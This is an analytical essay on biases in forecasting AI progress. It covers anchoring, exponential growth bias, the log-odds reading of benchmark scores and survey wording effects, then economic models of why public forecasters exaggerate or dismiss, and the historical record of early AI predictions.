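Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too soon. *Anchoring effect* describes another of their tasks that shows this. Participants had five seconds to estimate either 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 or the same product in reverse. The median estimate was 512 for those who started with the small numbers and 2,250 for those who started with the large ones. The correct answer is 40,320. Participants had time for only a few steps, and both groups adjusted too little from their partial results.

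The rival explanation, selective recall, is that people deciding whether a quantity could be as high as the anchor think of reasons why it might be, and still have those reasons in mind when they make their own estimate. Mussweiler and Strack (2000) asked Germans whether their country's average temperature was above or below a given figure, which was high for some people and low for others. Those given the high figure were then quicker to recognize words related to summer, and those given the low figure were quicker to recognize words related to winter.

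Both explanations of anchoring are probably right in different cases. Epley and Gilovich found that warnings and payments reduced the error when people came up with the starting point themselves, such as 1776 when asked what year George Washington became president. The same measures did little when the experimenter supplied the number. If a public date for human-level AI anchors forecasters by bringing supporting evidence to mind, telling them to think harder won't help much, because they will still be relying on one-sided evidence.

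Expertise protects against anchoring less than experts tend to assume. In 1987 Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and students tour a house in Arizona and estimate its value, after giving them different asking prices. By Kahneman's later account, the agents' estimates moved by 41% of the difference in asking price and the students' by 48%. The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, while the agents denied it. An asking price carries some information about value, so part of that influence may have been reasonable. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested an anchor with no bearing on the case, having German legal professionals roll loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 3 proposed about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 about eight.

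Knowing the particular quantity does reduce anchoring, since someone who knows the height of Everest has no need to guess it. Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013) found weaker anchoring among people who knew more about the subject of the question. AI researchers know the current score on a benchmark, but nobody knows the 2028 score, so on questions about the future they are closer to the lawyers than to someone who knows Everest's height.

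### Growth that compounds

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people pollution index values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for five successive years. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before. Participants estimated the index five years later, when continued growth at that rate would bring it to roughly 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't improve their answers, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

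Stango and Zinman (2009) studied the same error in household finance. At 10% interest a year, $1,000 grows to about $17,400 in 30 years, but a person who adds $100 each year in their head arrives at $4,000. In American survey data, households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences between households. The bias therefore seems to affect decisions with real money at stake, although survey data can't rule out every other cause.

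Exponential growth bias, the failure to compound a known growth rate, doesn't explain every AI forecast that was too slow, because it causes little error over one year. Suppose the time horizon of AI systems is one hour and doubles every six months. After a year it is four hours, while a forecaster who adds an hour every six months would predict three. After four years it is 256 hours, and the same forecaster would predict nine. Many of the misses that forecasters can already score came on questions only a year or two ahead, where the more important mistake was usually expecting too low a growth rate.

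### Reading a benchmark score

Benchmark scores present a related problem because they can't grow exponentially forever. A score stops at 100%, so progress typically follows an S-shaped curve that is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the top. A common way to straighten this curve is to convert each score into log-odds. For a score p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

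L = ln(p / (1 − p))

METR's time-horizon curve has the same form. The log-odds of success on a task of length t are a − b ln t, so if a system's overall strength a rises steadily, the log-odds do too. This holds only roughly on a benchmark with tasks of mixed difficulty.

A rise from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, from 0.0204 to 0.0417. Multiplying the odds of a 10% score by the same factor raises them from 0.111 to 0.227, which is a score of about 18%. A reader who thinks in percentage points would expect 12%. The table shows how a benchmark score changes if its odds keep rising by this factor.

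| Steps after a score of 2% | Equal steps in log-odds | Equal steps of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 15% | 8% |
| 5 | 42% | 12% |
| 7 | 75% | 16% |
| 10 | 96% | 22% |

Todd admitted to treating each percentage point as equal progress (with the 18% rounded up to 20%), and that mistake fits the pattern of Todd's errors. Besides the FrontierMath forecast, Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts started from the flat part of the curve, where several years of real improvement can look like very little.

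Near the top of the scale, the same mistake leads people to predict progress that is too fast. A system that has just gone from 50% to 70% will not usually gain another 20 points from the same amount of improvement. A forecaster who makes this mistake could therefore seem skeptical about a new benchmark and enthusiastic about an old one, even without having an opinion about hype.

### A stale revenue figure

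A survey of forecasts for 2025 shows underestimated growth and possibly anchoring. The AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It measures how much people pay to use AI, not what AI can do, but the numbers are unusually easy to analyze. Epoch AI reports that the question came with a baseline of $4.7 billion, the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

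The $4.7 billion baseline was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had reached about $5.5 billion and Anthropic about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion before counting xAI. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth from the old baseline. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion. The forecast was $14.4 billion too low, so about $5.8 billion of the error (40%) came from the old baseline and $8.6 billion (60%) from underestimating growth. The split is closer to even if the two errors are compared as ratios instead of dollars.

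This assumes that respondents took the $4.7 billion as the figure for December and applied a year's growth to it. A careful respondent who noticed the August date would have allowed for about 16 months, and 3.4-fold growth in 16 months is about 2.5-fold in 12. Multiplying $6.4 billion by 2.5 gives $16 billion, exactly the median forecast. On that reading, the old figure caused none of the error, which came entirely from underestimating growth that was actually about 4.8-fold. Many respondents' written explanations extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which gives this reading some support. Some respondents may also have predicted total revenue for the year, which would be lower, although only two of the 33 who gave reasons clearly did so.

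It is also doubtful that the old figure acted as an anchor in the psychologists' sense. Respondents had been told that it was the baseline, and multiplying a baseline by a growth rate is a sound method. Anyone misled by it was misinformed, which is different from being pulled by a number they should have ignored. Only an experiment that gave different baselines to different people could separate the two. Answers to another question in the survey suggest that a low starting figure doesn't always lower forecasts. The organizers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, and some people who forecast SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, reasoned from an old score of 55% when the latest was 72%. The median forecast was still 88%, above the outcome of 81%.

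Exponential growth bias doesn't explain the revenue miss well either. People who write "2–3× per year" are already thinking in multiples. They based the multiple on past growth in an industry where nearly fivefold growth at that scale would have seemed outlandish. This was defensible but turned out wrong. It also seems unlikely that they guessed low to protect their reputations, because they were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

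### Too little reaction to strong evidence

People also misjudge how much a piece of evidence should change their minds. Tversky and Kahneman described an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are one color and one-third another. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. Most people feel that the first person has much better evidence that the urn is mostly red, because 80% of the first sample is red, compared with 60% of the second.

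The second sample is in fact the stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red. Each red ball is twice as probable if the urn is mostly red as if it is mostly white, and each white ball is half as probable. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 raised to the power of the difference between the number of red balls and the number of white ones. That is 2³, or 8 to 1, for the first sample and 2⁴, or 16 to 1, for the second. Besides ranking the samples wrongly, people usually give odds far less extreme than either of these. A short demonstration in which an AI system gets 4 tasks out of 5 right is like the first sample, and a long and less striking evaluation is like the second.

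Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in data from sports betting and financial markets. (Thaler also designed the test of motivated reasoning with truthful and lying sources.) Their explanation is that people can usually tell which way to revise a belief but have only a vague sense of how far, so they make moderate revisions however strong the evidence is.

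Suppose an AI forecaster gives fast progress a 10% chance. A new measurement that is 16 times as probable under fast progress as under slow progress should raise the estimate to 64%. If the forecaster treats it as only 4 times as probable, the estimate rises to just 31%. A clever demonstration that is 1.2 times as probable under fast progress should raise the original 10% to just under 12%, but a forecaster who treats it as twice as probable will go to 18%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is what we would expect from the experiments. Such a forecaster overreacts to demonstrations and underreacts to solid measurements, even with no audience to please.

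A small revision to a forecast can be reasonable. Todd, unsure whether the recent speed-up would last, often put forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one. Someone who started from the old trend and adjusted too little would do the same, but so would a reasonable person who thought both trends equally likely. The faster trend did continue, but that doesn't mean even odds were a mistake at the time.

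### How the wording of a survey moves the date

The way a survey asks its question can move an expert's forecast by decades. The 69-year gap mentioned earlier, between 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for full automation of labor, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The labor question asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and both versions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." This rules out Sarma and colleagues' partial explanation for the later date, that it requires economic deployment as well as capability.

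An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys as well, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. An earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists several possible reasons. Respondents may have thought about adoption despite being told not to, or may have assumed that occupations involve physical work and tasks don't. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. That request would bring the hardest jobs to mind just before the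 estimate, which is how selective recall is supposed to work, although the survey wasn't designed to test this.

Grace and colleagues properly tested a second difference in the survey's wording by randomly assigning respondents to one of two question forms. Half gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its chance of being feasible within certain numbers of years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first form and 34 years away with the second. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers before any statistical processing.

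| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| All occupations | 70 | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

Respondents who had to name a year said AI would have a 50% chance of doing all tasks in 20 years, while those who had to name a probability put the chance at that point at 30%. Respondents were randomly assigned to one form of the question, so the wording must have caused the difference. Anchoring is one plausible reason, since a list that runs to 40 or 50 years suggests that the answer lies in that range. The experiment does not show which form gives the more accurate answer.

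Because of these differences, an enthusiast can selectively quote 2047 and a skeptic 2116, both from the same researchers in the same month. Adamczewski found that the earlier date has been reported far more widely. He combined the answers to both questions and got a median of 2073, but he would rather people quoted a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### The argument over LEAP's three scenarios

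The wording of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI, also drew criticism. One question in its first wave, in 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that this was already ambitious. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the median date for a reliable household robot was 2032. If the slowest option assumes a lot of progress, it could act as an anchor and pull every answer upward.

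The institute's researchers replied that respondents had to pick the scenario that fitted best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. They added that some people thought the slow scenario barely went beyond existing systems. Nobody gave a random part of the panel a more modest slow scenario, so the anchoring claim remains untested. Bouchard thought the chance of the slow scenario was well below one in a thousand. That now looks far too low for the software part, given the 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November 2026, but that result doesn't cover the robots.

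A second criticism led to a correction. The institute's report had stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The forum writer titotal showed, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, that the panel had answered a different question. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert might think that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it came, and that 20% would choose it even if it didn't. That expert's best answer to the question would be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, rather than 23%.

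The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody can now tell how many panelists gave a probability and how many gave a share of votes. The institute corrected the text to describe the 23% as a predicted share of panelists, and maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. It had chosen the odd wording because a prediction about the panel's vote can be scored in 2030, unlike an opinion about "rapid progress". titotal suggested asking for both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that a later wave asked panelists directly for their timelines for the rapid scenario.

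### Famous dates and recent disappointments

Public debate also supplies anchors. The best known is probably 2027, from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A reader who has just been arguing about 2027 and then has to forecast when AI will reach some capability might start from that year and move later, but not far enough. Being asked whether AI could reach it by 2027 might also bring the fastest recent progress to mind. A disappointment could have the opposite effect, because when a heavily promoted system turns out only slightly better than the last one, that small improvement is the obvious starting point for the next forecast, and failures are easy to recall.

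All of this is inference from experiments on other subjects. No study covered here has randomly shown AI forecasters a bold date or a recent failure and measured the effect on their estimates. An observer also can't recognize anchoring from the dates alone. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, returned their forecast for an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027, after the most bullish member of the group had put even odds on such a system arriving before 2029. An old anchor could make people quick to return to a familiar date. But the group gave a specific reason for the change, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and anyone who accepted that figure would have had reason to move their date earlier.

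An experiment on famous dates could also help to separate anchoring from contrarianism, because the two should push skeptics in opposite directions. Researchers could ask one group of skeptics for a date straight away and show another group a confident prediction of 2027 first. The second group should give earlier dates than the first if anchoring is stronger, even if its members reject the prediction, and later dates if contrarianism is stronger.

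## What public forecasters gain by exaggerating or dismissing

A forecaster can hold a sound belief but announce a different one for personal gain. Economists have modeled this for people who forecast growth, interest rates and company earnings. In their models, the same person can gain from understating a number in one setting and overstating it in another.

Suppose a magazine asks forecasters how long the best AI system's 50% time horizon will be at the end of next year. Published evidence, which everyone knows, points to 40 hours. One forecaster has also run private tests, which taken alone point to 60 hours. The two are equally reliable, so that forecaster's honest forecast is the average, 50 hours.

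### Staying close to the shared view

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Able managers receive useful information and the others receive noise, but nobody knows who is able, including the managers. Employers judge them by what they chose and how the investment turned out. Because able managers tend to receive the same information, agreeing with a colleague looks like a sign of ability. The second manager may therefore copy the first and ignore good private information, since a failed investment does less harm to a manager's reputation when both made the same choice.

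The managers' choices are yes or no, so the model doesn't produce an exact figure for the time-horizon example. But the incentive is clearly to move from 50 toward 40.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that this result depended on able managers making similar errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it doesn't, except in special cases, such as when success and failure start out exactly equally likely. They also showed that in simple cases, managers protecting a reputation behave the same way as investors who are only learning from earlier choices.

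In a later model, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, considered a single forecaster who wants to seem well informed. The audience waits for the outcome and then works out how good the forecaster's private evidence must have been. If the audience assumes that forecasters are honest, the reasoning in the example goes like this:

1. An announcement of 50 tells the audience that the private evidence pointed to 60.
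2. The forecaster expects the outcome to be about 50, so evidence of 60 will probably look 10 hours off.
3. The forecaster would rather seem to have had evidence of 50. An honest person with that evidence would have announced 45, halfway between 40 and 50, so the forecaster announces 45.

This works only on a trusting audience. An audience that expects the trick will correct for it, and Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that there is then no equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy) where the forecaster reveals all of the private evidence. In one equilibrium, the forecaster says only whether that evidence was above or below 40. If the standard deviation of the outcome around 40 is 20 hours, the audience should interpret "above" as about 51. Forecasts are then vague but not too low on average. Someone who says AI will improve "faster than most people think" is making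 this kind of forecast, and would say the same thing whether their evidence pointed to 41 hours or 90.

Forecasters who know they are good, by contrast, have an incentive to depart from the consensus. Well-informed people have reason to stray further from it, so straying can make a forecaster look well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite findings that older economic forecasters deviate more from the consensus and older fund managers make bolder investments. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which compares award-winning stock analysts with runners-up, likewise predicts less herding among people with strong reputations.

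A laboratory test partly supports the reputation model. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported their information more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the model predicts, but the model didn't predict all of the results.

### When only the best forecast wins

Now suppose the magazine gives a prize for the closest forecast, and many people enter. A forecast is worth more if it is likely to be right and if few rivals would share the prize.

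If the rivals are all honest, their forecasts cluster around 40 hours. With a standard deviation of 20 hours, moving from 50 to 60 lowers the forecaster's chance of being right by 22%. But the number of rivals who would also be right falls by 31%, so the expected prize rises by about 13%. The best announcement is exactly 60, the same number the forecaster would announce if there were no published evidence.

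The rivals can reason this way too, and once they all exaggerate, the unusual numbers become crowded. In equilibrium everyone puts this weight on their private evidence:

w = (√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2

Here r is the reliability of the private evidence relative to the shared evidence, measured by inverse variance. When the two are equally reliable, r = 1, w is about 0.62 instead of the honest 0.5, and the forecast is 52.4. A reader who knows the rules can work backward from 52.4 to the private evidence of 60, so predictable exaggeration hides less information than the vagueness in the reputation model does.

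Ottaviani and Sørensen leave out forecasters who profit from what the audience does with the forecast. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines that third motive with the other two. The differences between the motives are easier to see if we also consider a forecaster whose private tests point to only 20 hours.

| What the forecaster is rewarded for | Private evidence of 60 | Private evidence of 20 |
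|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 | 30 |
| Seeming well informed, to a trusting audience | 45 | 35 |
| Seeming well informed, to an audience that expects tricks | "above 40" (read as 51) | "below 40" (read as 29) |
| Winning a contest against honest rivals | 60 | 20 |
| Winning a contest in which everyone exaggerates | 52.4 | 27.6 |
| Persuading investors that AI will improve quickly | above 50 | above 30 |

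A contest makes forecasters exaggerate whichever view they already hold, optimistic or pessimistic, while a founder's need for money always pushes forecasts upward. Hype and contrarianism can both come from a wish to be noticed.

### Economists with a reason to be noticed

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that the pursuit of publicity can lead forecasters to make different predictions even when they all believe the same thing. In their model, employers pay forecasters for accuracy and also for the publicity that comes from being right when few others are. If only accuracy counts, everyone announces the average expected outcome. If only publicity counts, the share of forecasters predicting each outcome matches its probability. For example, if everyone agrees that a certain growth rate has a 5% chance of occurring, 5% of forecasters will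 predict it, because if fewer did, someone could gain by switching to it.

They tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth for the year ahead, made by 129 firms between 1976 and 1995. Forecasts from industrial corporations, which use them mainly for planning, were on average 0.37 percentage points from the consensus. Those from independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from press coverage, averaged 0.82 points. The type of firm explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in their direction.

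Forecasts that strayed from the consensus were usually less accurate. Only one of the 38 firms with long records beat the consensus over the whole period. Four firms beat it in the first half, but none of those four beat it again in the second.

The findings fit the model, but Laster and colleagues accept that they have only indirect evidence of forecasters acting strategically. They describe another explanation, the "Rolodex hypothesis", in which forecasters profit from being known as permanent bulls or bears, whether or not they are right, because journalists know to call them for an extreme view. This seems to fit much of the AI debate better, since commentators tend to stay on one side for years and no annual event honors the most accurate.

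Another test uses forecast errors. In a contest, forecasts above the consensus should be too high on average, and forecasts below it too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that recent studies of stock analysts' earnings forecasts clearly show this pattern, although other economists have questioned whether such tests are statistically reliable. Ehrbeck and Waldmann found the same pattern in interest rate forecasts. For every 0.1 point that a forecast was above the previous month's consensus, the error increased by 0.056 to 0.079 points.

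Ehrbeck and Waldmann attributed this to psychology, while Laster and colleagues argued that a desire for publicity could explain it. In the example, someone who sincerely trusts their own tests too much would also announce more than 50. The pattern shows exaggeration, but it doesn't show whether the forecasters knew they were exaggerating.

### Fame and accuracy

Audiences may reward the wrong people even if every forecaster is sincere. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's surveys of economic forecasters to argue that correctly calling an extreme event can indicate poor judgment. Denrell said in an interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record overall. That analyst's forecasts missed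 by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a maker of $250 jeans that couldn't keep up with demand. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* argues that people who overreact to evidence make more extreme predictions and so correctly predict more of the extreme events. To see how large this effect might be in the time-horizon example, suppose one forecaster combines the shared and private evidence properly, and another reports only what the private tests suggest. With a standard deviation of 20 hours, outcomes exceed 80 hours about once in 44 rounds. When that happens, the second forecaster has a 64% chance of having predicted a result above 80, compared with only 6% for the first. But about four-fifths of the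 second forecaster's predictions above 80 are wrong, and their typical error is 20 hours, compared with 14 for the first.

Denrell and Fang's field data are limited. A critic at Daily Speculations complained that the data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the measure of success was unfamiliar. The forecasters' motives are also unclear. Denrell chose the survey because the participants had no incentive to be optimistic, but Ottaviani and Sørensen use the same newspaper's survey as an example of a contest, because the newspaper writes up the winner.

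This result may not apply to AI, because it depends on extreme outcomes being rare. If the consensus is too low year after year, as Todd found for recent AI progress, someone who always exaggerates will beat it without having better judgment. They deserve credit for being right, but a series of correct forecasts in the same direction during one long boom is closer to a single success than to several independent ones.

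For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Experts whom journalists consulted more often were more overconfident. Those who explained everything with one big idea were less accurate than those who drew on many, but one big idea is easier to present on television. The link between fame and overconfidence is a correlation, so fame might cause overconfidence, or producers might prefer overconfident guests. The experts answered anonymously, which suggests that their overconfidence was not just a performance.

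### Harsh critics and confident advisers

People can seem more intelligent when they dismiss things. The psychologist Teresa Amabile wrote positive and negative versions of two book reviews by the same New York Times reviewer. According to Hot Air's *A sad fact of life* (2014), 55 students rated the negative reviewer as smarter and more competent, but also as less warm and more cruel. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes related research in which people became more critical when they thought their audience had higher status than they did. This suggests that people may be harsh to impress others, though a demanding audience might also just make them more careful.

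Amabile acknowledged in her 1983 paper that earlier studies had found apparently contradictory results, and 55 students judging book reviews are weak evidence about AI commentary. Stavrova and Ehlebracht found a similar pattern in a larger set of studies, published as *The Cynical Genius Illusion* (2019). They found that people expect cynics to do better on intellectual tasks, although cynics tend to score lower on tests of cognitive ability. But they studied distrust of other people, and someone can distrust technology companies without distrusting people in general.

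Sounding confident can help forecasters win over an audience, whether they exaggerate AI capability or dismiss it. Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare two invented advisers who gave probabilities that stocks would rise. Many preferred the one whose probabilities were more extreme than the results justified. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, also found that people prefer confident advisers to those who say they are "not sure". But they found no general dislike of advice that contained probabilities or ranges, and participants choosing between two advisers tended to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. This suggests that a forecaster can confidently say "there is a 30% chance" without losing much appeal.

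Confidence can also backfire. In a mock trial study by Tenney and colleagues (2007), a confident witness who turned out to be wrong about a detail lost more credibility than a hesitant one. But this happens only if the audience discovers the mistake, which is very unlikely with a forecast of human-level AI "within a generation" or a claim that it will never come.

### Who gains what in the AI debate

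Leaders of AI companies have the most obvious reasons to overstate. Predicting a major advance by an early date helps them raise money for computing, and ambitious researchers would rather join a company that seems close to a historic breakthrough. Customers may also sign contracts early for fear of falling behind. But a missed date can damage a company's credibility, and investors can sue over misleading statements. A leader who fears regulation also has a reason to describe the technology as ordinary.

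Critics also have a ready audience for newsletters and books among people who feel annoyed or threatened by AI, and they may lose subscribers if they start to find it impressive. Institutions that want a balanced panel need a skeptic. Researchers who warn about dangerous AI face pressure to make it seem more advanced, because donors and officials are more likely to act if the danger seems close.

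Academics risk ridicule if they believe a claim that collapses. Disappointed funders withdrew from the field during two "AI winters", so older researchers have seen the harm credulity can do. Dismissing a real advance has usually been less risky, since a cautious person can say that the evidence wasn't yet in. But academics also apply for grants, which gives them a reason to promise results. Journalists can get a good story from either a miracle or a fiasco. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied 760 British news articles about AI and found that nearly 60% centered on industry products and announcements, which gave companies an advantage in setting the terms of the coverage.

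There is little evidence that anyone has changed a forecast for personal gain. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI. That is good evidence of hype for gain, but the claims were about existing products, not the future. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) came closer to testing forecasters' motives. They used 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to check a popular theory that people choose a date just before their own expected death, so that they might live to benefit. The data didn't support the theory. More than a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead, which is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away to avoid embarrassment. However, honest forecasters may also choose that range for things they can imagine but don't know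 how to build.

### Promises that change the outcome

Sociologists who study technology dispute the economic models' assumption that a forecast can't affect what it predicts. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Borup and colleagues argue that expectations help to create the future they describe by attracting money, recruiting allies and dividing up the work. The standard example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies treated it as a schedule and planned their research to meet it.

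A founder who announces 60 hours might therefore raise enough money to lift the likely result from 50 to 55. The announcement would still be hype, but a scorer who looked only at the outcome would see a miss of 5 hours instead of 10. Dismissal could similarly pull the result down towards a low forecast by driving investors away. The effect is probably larger for one company's product than for the whole field, where many well-funded rivals pursue the same goals.

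Borup and colleagues also discuss the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea that certainty about a technology is often greatest among people who are committed to it but don't build it. The builders know what goes wrong in the laboratory. If this holds for AI, investors and salespeople should make more confident forecasts than engineers at the same company, which a survey could check.

Criticism can inflate expectations as well. In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. A critic who warns that an advertising algorithm can control voters' minds, for example, repeats the advertising company's sales pitch. Vinsel argued that such critics gain importance from the supposed power of what they attack, while duller and more certain problems get less attention.

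Criti-hype raises estimates of what AI can do, so we can't assume that a critic's forecasts will be too low. Vinsel's essay relies on examples and doesn't measure how common criti-hype is. Some frightening claims are also true. For example, someone who repeated the companies' warnings in 2024 that AI would soon find serious software flaws was right.

### What a motive proves

The main objection to explaining forecasts by the forecaster's motives is that a motive doesn't make a claim false. A company leader may have a financial interest in predicting early dates but may have seen results that nobody outside the company has. A critic may have built a career on doubting AI because the doubts were well founded. A motive gives readers a reason to ask for independent evidence, and if that evidence is available, the motive hardly matters.

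Some people also argue against their apparent interest. Yann LeCun, while chief AI scientist at Meta, kept saying that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, although Meta was spending billions of dollars on them. This looks like strong evidence of sincerity, but LeCun also favored a rival approach and left in late 2025 to start a company based on it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and became far better known to the public as a result. Most public figures have several interests, so an observer who looks for a selfish motive will nearly always find one, and these examples do not show that LeCun or Hinton was insincere.

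A better test would compare the forecasts the same people make with and without their names attached. If a critic consistently predicted faster progress when anonymous, or a founder slower progress, the difference would be hard to explain as ordinary misjudgment. This test might still miss some distortion. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite research suggesting that economists in an anonymous survey face incentives similar to those in public ones, and one likely reason is that they submit the same numbers they sell to clients. An AI commentator known for predicting a particular date may also repeat it anonymously, out of habit or because they have come to believe it.

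## The record of enthusiasts and company leaders

Enthusiasts have made dated predictions about AI since the field began. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints four that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made in a 1957 lecture. They predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

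The chess forecast came true when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it took 40 years instead of ten. AI has now clearly proved important new theorems, but the deadline was 1967. The forecasts about music and psychology are too vague to score.

In 1957 the evidence was a few programs that could find proofs, play decent checkers or compose counterpoint. Simon, who delivered the lecture, warned that successful examples were "still very few" but gave the dates anyway. The forecasts therefore count as hype, though he seems to have believed them. He never conceded that they had failed. When Rapaport and Simon (1998) exchanged emails about the chess forecast, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

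Some famous early forecasts are less damning in context. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had many other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was much too early if a generation is about 30 years.

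Simon also wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. This is a weak reason, because comparative advantage depends on relative costs, and people would have it in some jobs even if machines were better at all of them.

Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. People who know the period only from its famous quotations will therefore overestimate the field's optimism.

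### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) took 95 dates for human-level AI from a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The date was 16 to 25 years ahead in 34% of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and in 39% of the other 33. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

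That conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

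| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The people trying to build general AI were much more optimistic than other AI researchers. Either incentives or self-selection could explain the difference, and the groups are small.

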